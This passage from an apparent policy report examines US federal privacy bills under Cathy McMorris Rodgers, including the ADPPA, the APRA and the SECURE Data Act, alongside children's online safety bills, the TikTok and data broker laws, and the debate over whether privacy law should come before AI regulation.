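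Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the new draft a "significant step backward" in The Record. The American Civil Liberties Union and 55 other groups asked the committee to restore the provisions or at least postpone the vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Audit Removal From Bill Draft Sparks Civil Rights Worries* (2024). The National Consumer Law Center (2024) called the bill "worse than no bill" and also objected to its treatment of state law and credit bureaus. Two years earlier, a similar coalition had urged Nancy Pelosi to bring the ADPPA to a vote.

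Another new weakness in the June draft was its exemption for data that stays on a person's own device. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee told Axios that this was a "massive loophole" that would grow as AI allowed devices to do more processing themselves. The exemption required the company not to transfer the data, to secure it, and to let the owner see and delete it. Even so, an AI assistant on a phone could have read its owner's messages and built a detailed profile for any purpose, as long as the data never left the phone.

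Dropping the section, which mattered most to McMorris Rodgers's allies on the left, did not win over the Republican leaders. On June 27 the committee cancelled its vote on the APRA and ten other bills. The APRA still contained the private right of action, the provision that mattered most to her opponents on the right, and Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) attributed the cancellation to Republican opposition to it. Kerry cites reports that Johnson and Scalise had warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the vote. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), she called privacy legislation "foundational to our future" and asked parents to join her fight. The record at GovInfo (2024) shows no action on the bill after its referral to the committee on June 25.

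Frank Pallone's position was less clear by then. In December 2023 he had argued that a privacy law could be the basis of AI regulation only if it included algorithmic accountability because, he said in remarks published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, AI systems had already discriminated against women applying for jobs and people of color seeking housing. He wanted developers to run "every test they can" before releasing a model. He was right that data minimization was not enough on its own, since it requires no such tests.

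Yet Pallone cosponsored the June 25 bill, which had no algorithm section. He may have hoped to restore it in committee. In September he offered a smaller APRA as an amendment to a children's bill, whose text lists no section on civil rights or algorithms. According to IAPP's *Questions linger as US House committee approves children's online safety bills*, he left out the most contentious parts to restart talks between the parties, then withdrew the amendment. Like McMorris Rodgers, he evidently thought a privacy law without algorithm rules was better than none.

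### Children and the algorithms that target them

McMorris Rodgers felt most strongly about algorithms where they concerned children. She told Fox News that companies build their algorithms on the data they collect and then use those algorithms "to target children". A social media company records what a child watches, for how long, and what the child does next. It trains a model on those records to predict what will keep the child watching. If a girl lingers on a video about dieting, the model may show her more extreme ones. In *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup* (2024), she said that the APRA would get to the "root cause" by limiting the data, and that Congress could then add other protections.

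Platforms do use data to target children, but data minimization would probably have limited this less than she suggested. A feed depends most on records of the child's own activity in the app, and a platform could argue that it needed those records to provide the personalized feed its users had asked for. The APRA would have had a clearer effect on advertising, since the May draft banned targeted ads to anyone under 17, but changing the feed itself required a different law.

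The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) was meant to be that law. It would have required social media companies to turn off data-driven algorithms for minors and set their accounts to safe defaults. The Senate's version also included a "duty of care", under which companies had to take reasonable steps in designing their products to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. A companion bill, the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0), would have updated the 1998 children's privacy law in several ways:

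- It extended protection from children under 13 to everyone under 17.
- It covered companies that should have realized a user was young, not only those that actually knew.
- It banned advertising aimed at individual minors and limited the data companies could collect on them.

The Senate passed the two bills together in July 2024 by 91 votes to 3. Gabby Miller (2024) reported in *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance* that McMorris Rodgers's committee approved its own versions by voice vote on September 18. The committee had changed both bills to address concerns about censorship. Critics feared that companies facing penalties for harmful content would remove lawful speech to be safe. Scalise was not satisfied and told The Washington Times that there was "still more work to be done".

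Some Democrats thought the changes to KOSA had gone too far. Raul Ruiz of California complained that the House version "only requires social media companies to guard against physical violence and harassment", according to BakerHostetler's *An Update on KOSA and COPPA 2.0*. If he was right, the bill would have done little about the eating disorders and self-harm that McMorris Rodgers had described. The House did not vote on either bill before she left office.

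In December 2025, under her successor as chair, Brett Guthrie, a subcommittee approved 18 children's bills, including new versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0, as LaCasse reported in *COPPA 2.0, KOSA among 18 children's online safety bills advanced*. On March 5, 2026, the full committee sent a package containing KOSA to the House floor. The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 unanimously the same day, but Guthrie had pulled the House version from the committee's agenda, according to IAPP's *US Energy and Commerce Committee advances KIDS Act to full House*. Neither bill had yet passed both chambers. By this point, neither party was waiting for a comprehensive privacy law, which McMorris Rodgers had wanted as the foundation for these bills.

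### TikTok and the data brokers

McMorris Rodgers had much more success when the threat was foreign. On March 23, 2023, her committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, for about five hours. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, and members of both parties feared that the Chinese government could use the app to obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. McMorris Rodgers told Chew, "Your platform should be banned." He said that TikTok was moving American users' data to servers run by the US company Oracle, but she was unconvinced.

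A year later, on March 7, 2024, the committee approved two bills, each 50–0. The first, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The House passed it 352–65 on March 13. The second, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, came from Pallone and McMorris Rodgers. The House passed it 414–0 on March 20.

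Congressional leaders then extended ByteDance's deadline to 270 days, with a possible 90 more, and attached both bills to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The House approved the part containing the two bills 360–58 on April 20, and the Senate passed the whole package 79–18 on April 23. President Biden signed it the next day, 17 days after McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell had released the APRA. The two bills had advantages over the APRA. They did not override state privacy laws or create a new right to sue, and leaders of both chambers badly wanted to pass the package that carried them.

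The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on January 17, 2025. It relied on the government's interest in keeping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, and did not need to decide whether fear of a manipulated feed would have been enough. The ruling gives some support to McMorris Rodgers's view that regulation should start with data. But the law also addressed an algorithm directly, by requiring that a valid sale end any cooperation with ByteDance on operating TikTok's recommendation system.

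President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture in which Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and MGX, each held 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent threshold for foreign control. The venture licensed the underlying technology from ByteDance and was to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Trump had declared the arrangement a valid sale, though it is debatable whether such a license amounts to continued cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm.

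The data broker law has been in force since June 2024. It forbids brokers to sell or otherwise provide Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The data includes health and financial records, biometric and genetic information, private messages and precise location. A broker therefore cannot lawfully sell Americans' medical records to a Chinese AI developer for training a model. The FTC can seek civil penalties for violations.

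The law defines a broker as a company that sells data it did not collect directly from the people the data describes, so it doesn't cover an app that sells its own users' records. A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts many such sales to China when they involve large amounts of data. Neither measure limits sales to American companies, so the maker of the diabetes app could still sell its users' records to an American data firm, which could train the insurer's model on them, subject mainly to state law and the FTC's general powers.

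## The main disagreements: state law, private lawsuits and what should come first

Without a comprehensive federal law, what a company may do with a person's data still depends largely on where that person lives. McMorris Rodgers wanted a single national rule, but both of her bills faced disagreement over how many state laws the federal one would displace and whether individuals could sue. Kerry calls these "endgame" issues because lawmakers already have plenty of model language and the choice is political. McMorris Rodgers's view that privacy law should come before AI regulation started a separate dispute, which has become more pressing since she left Congress.

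### State law

In her September 2023 speech, McMorris Rodgers said that widely varying state laws hurt small businesses and "fail to adequately protect people's privacy equally", as The Record reported. The argument about compliance costs is strongest for businesses like small online shops, which may sell in every state but cannot afford a lawyer to follow every legislature. A national law would also protect people in states that have not passed a privacy law.

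She expected the FTC to make matters worse with the privacy rules it was considering, which she called "yet another layer" on top of the state laws. In April 2023 she told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the FTC should be "the preeminent data protection agency in the world", but only "at the direction of Congress".

California officials wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, called this a "floor" rather than a "ceiling." As an example of what the APRA might have overridden, the agency cited rules it was drafting in 2024 that would let people stop companies from training automated decision-making systems on their personal information. Neither of McMorris Rodgers's bills gave people that specific right, although data minimization would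 have ruled out some of the training.

Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat, declined to bring the ADPPA to the House floor for a vote because California leaders opposed the loss of state law, Kerry writes. But he spoke with influential members of the state's delegation who would have defied her if the bill had reached the floor.

The ADPPA would have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions, including all five comprehensive privacy laws that states had passed by then. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have exempted sixteen categories of state law, among them general consumer protection and data breach notification. It also would have preserved a few laws by name, including Illinois's biometric and genetic privacy laws and Californians' right to sue after a data breach. California's regulator could have enforced the federal law but probably not the state's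 own, according to BCLP's *Recently amended pending federal privacy legislation continues to receive support and criticism*.

The APRA had the same basic structure. Its exceptions covered employee privacy and health information, and on a plain reading they would have left in force the health data law that McMorris Rodgers's state, Washington, passed in 2023. The bill no longer protected the Illinois and California laws by name, though it let people claim those laws' remedies in some federal suits. California's regulator thought the bill displaced too much state law, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted it to displace more.

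House Republicans took the Chamber's side in April 2026 when they released the SECURE Data Act, which would displace all state laws that relate to its provisions. In a 1993 railroad case, the Supreme Court treated "covering", which is closer to the wording of McMorris Rodgers's bills, as narrower than "relating to", so the new bill would probably displace more state law than either of hers. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Frank Pallone said at a June 3 hearing that Californians would lose the ability to make every data broker delete their data in one step. He said state laws on wiretapping, robocalls and children's online safety would also be displaced. Pallone opposes the bill, and courts might read it more narrowly than he does.

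Jon Leibowitz, the former FTC chair, defended the ADPPA in 2023 as stronger than any single state law, and taken as a whole it probably was. Most state laws let a company collect whatever data its disclosed purposes require, while the ADPPA allowed collection only for a fixed list of purposes. Nearly all state laws also rule out private suits. California's permits them only over data security failures, according to Steptoe's *American Privacy Rights Act*.

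However, Leibowitz's claim fails for some individual provisions, including one that matters for AI. Virginia's law already let people opt out of profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but the ADPPA had no such opt-out. Maryland and Connecticut have since adopted limits on collection like the ADPPA's, and Maryland forbids the sale of sensitive data, which the ADPPA would in some cases have allowed with consent. A federal ceiling set in 2022 could have prevented these later state protections, but it would have protected people in the many states that still have no comprehensive privacy law.

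Twelve states had comprehensive privacy laws in September 2023. In spring 2026 Kerry counted 20, the law firm Wiley counted 21 in *SECURE Data Act* (2026), and Roll Call reported 22. The counts probably differ because the sources disagree about which laws are comprehensive. More than half the states still have no such law, so McMorris Rodgers's point about unequal protection still holds.

The state laws are similar enough to weaken her point about cost. Kerry cites an analysis by Jordan Francis of the Future of Privacy Forum, which found that every state privacy law except California's followed the template of the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that failed in McMorris Rodgers's home state but shaped laws in 19 others. The details vary, but a company that complies with one of these laws has done much of the work needed to comply with another.

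Each new state law also gives more officials a law of their own to defend. Some of them would accept a federal law that overrides theirs if it were protective enough. Phil Weiser, the Democratic attorney general behind Colorado's law, told Kerry's side of the debate that he would support a preemptive federal law at least as protective as Colorado's. The ADPPA had a reasonable chance of meeting that standard, but the SECURE Data Act does not.

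### Private lawsuits

McMorris Rodgers accepted private lawsuits to get a deal. In March 2023, eight months after voting for a bill that allowed them, she warned that some "plaintiff attorneys" preferred laws so strict that businesses would break them and could be sued. Ted Cruz of Texas, who became the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee that year, opposed the APRA's private right of action.

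An Illinois case gives their worry some support. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a company violates the state's biometric privacy law every time it scans an employee's fingerprint without the required consent. White Castle, the defendant, had estimated that damages could exceed $17 billion. A company facing a sum like that may settle even a weak claim. The legislature limited such damages the following year.

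Advocates of private suits answer that regulators cannot pursue every violation and that regulators' priorities change with each election. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union, not a regulator, brought the case against Clearview AI.

Lawsuits against Facebook support both sides. Illinois residents sued the company in 2015 over a tool that recognized faces in photos, and it settled for $650 million. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the biometric law, and the state did not sue over the same technology until 2022. It then won a $1.4 billion settlement. Public enforcement can be severe, but people may have to wait years for an official to act.

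Both of McMorris Rodgers's bills allowed suits and tried to filter out the weaker ones:

| | ADPPA (2022) | APRA (April 2024) | SECURE Data Act (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When private suits could begin | Two years after enactment | Immediately, for certain violations | Never |
| Steps before suing | Notify the FTC or state attorney general; give the company a chance to fix the problem if seeking a court order or suing a smaller business | Give 30 days' notice before seeking damages, or 30 days to fix the problem before seeking a court order; neither applies to a "substantial privacy harm" | Not applicable |
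| Arbitration clauses signed before a dispute | Unenforceable for people under 18 | Unenforceable for minors, and for anyone alleging a "substantial privacy harm" | Not applicable |
| Public enforcers | FTC, state attorneys general and privacy authorities | Same | FTC and state attorneys general |

The disagreement over arbitration may matter most. Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Under the ADPPA, such a clause could have kept most adults out of court. IAPP's *Top takeaways from the draft American Privacy Rights Act* notes that Maria Cantwell objected to this gap. The APRA, which she wrote with McMorris Rodgers, partly closed it for claims of substantial privacy harm, which included financial losses of $10,000 or more.

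If the maker of the diabetes app had sold a user's records without her consent, the ADPPA would have let her sue once the two years had passed, unless she had accepted an arbitration clause. The APRA would have let her sue at once, but an arbitration clause would still have bound her unless she could allege a substantial harm. Under the SECURE Data Act, she could only complain to the FTC or her state's attorney general and hope that one of them took the case.

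The SECURE Data Act returns to McMorris Rodgers's November 2021 position on both state law and private lawsuits, and it drops the strict limits on data collection that she later accepted. It would let companies collect what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they disclose, so a company could collect more by rewriting its privacy policy. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told the June hearing that this was a step back from the earlier bipartisan bills.

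The ADPPA was an attempt to rely less on consent. Even some Republicans at the hearing doubted that consent works online. Cliff Bentz of Oregon said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes".

Kerry thinks no comprehensive bill can pass without a "grand bargain", in which Republicans get broad preemption and Democrats get strong protections and some right to sue. The ADPPA and the first APRA draft both contained such a bargain. Under the SECURE Data Act, Democrats would give up state laws for much less in return, so the bill is a poor way to get the national standard McMorris Rodgers wanted.

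### What should come first

Organizations that disagreed about much else supported McMorris Rodgers's view that privacy should come first. In a letter to her committee, *Consumer Privacy Should Be Featured at the Hearing* (2023), the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology called the ADPPA the "first step" against AI's harms. The group's reasons were that developers often train models on people's data without their knowledge, and that foreign adversaries could buy Americans' data from brokers to train their own models.

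The Chamber of Commerce also tied AI to privacy law. Quaadman (2023), who ran its technology center, told McMorris Rodgers that a national privacy standard "with full preemption" was vital to American leadership in AI. But he wanted a different law, warning that limits on data collection could make it harder to keep AI systems lawful and free of discrimination. For example, a lender that holds no data on its applicants' race will struggle to tell whether its model treats Black and white applicants differently. The ADPPA partly addressed this concern by letting companies use data to test their systems for bias.

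CDT and the Chamber agreed that privacy legislation should come first but disagreed about its purpose. CDT wanted to restrict the data available to AI developers, while the Chamber mainly wanted to make developers' access to data more certain. They could therefore agree on the order of legislation more easily than they could support the same bill.

Leibowitz favored passing privacy law first but thought Congress could work on an AI framework at the same time. One argument for going further, and writing AI rules whether or not a privacy law passes, is that privacy law does not address some dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Another is urgency. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who became one of her party's leading voices on AI, said in 2026 that AI's threats to security and jobs "are here and growing by the day". Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a privacy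 law, so AI rules that have to wait for one may never be written.

The House had begun to move away from McMorris Rodgers's view that privacy law should come before AI regulation even before she left Congress. In December 2024 a bipartisan task force led by two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published 89 recommendations on AI. Its members wanted privacy laws that applied to all technologies, but they treated privacy as one subject among many and did not ask Congress to legislate on it first.

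In 2025 many Republicans tried to settle AI preemption before privacy. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and Cruz championed it in the Senate. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led that effort, argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and online privacy. Her argument was close to McMorris Rodgers's, but she used it to protect state laws. In December President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

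By June 2026 the House was working on privacy and AI legislation at once, as Leibowitz had recommended. The day after the hearing on the SECURE Data Act, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

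This draft hardly overlaps with a privacy law. The ADPPA did not address such risks, and PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) points out that the draft leaves most companies that merely use AI outside its direct scope. The draft would therefore do little for a diabetic whose insurer uses a model to score her. Congress could pass either law without the other, which is evidence against calling privacy the foundation for "any" AI effort.

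Starting with AI also led to a fight over state law. For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Trahan's office said the draft would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into "a federal ceiling". California's regulator had made the same complaint about the APRA.

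The draft also offers some support for McMorris Rodgers's view that privacy law should come first. The laws it would displace include a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. If Congress passed AI preemption first, Californians could lose that rule before any federal privacy law limited what developers collect.

Sponsors then tried smaller bills. In July 2026, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the larger draft, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Key House members had similarly agreed in June to include privacy and data broker provisions in a children's safety bill, according to *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

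Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026 (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes plans that include independent testing of advanced models, legal liability for the harm AI causes, and protection from data centers' electricity costs, but not a comprehensive privacy law.

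Pallone, who may chair McMorris Rodgers's old committee, has changed his emphasis too. In 2023 he called privacy the bedrock of AI regulation. By July 2026 he was threatening to halt data center construction nationwide unless AI got guardrails, according to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026).

Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto could produce a light-touch compromise. Democrats could also try to attach AI rules to routine bills that Congress must pass every year.

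The SECURE Data Act has less time, because any bill still pending expires when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. When Legis1 reported on the June hearing, the bill's supporters had set no date for a committee vote. Kerry suggested in April that losing control of Congress might push Republicans to settle for a weaker bill in the final weeks, but he noted that similar incentives had not led Congress to pass the bills of 2022 or 2024.
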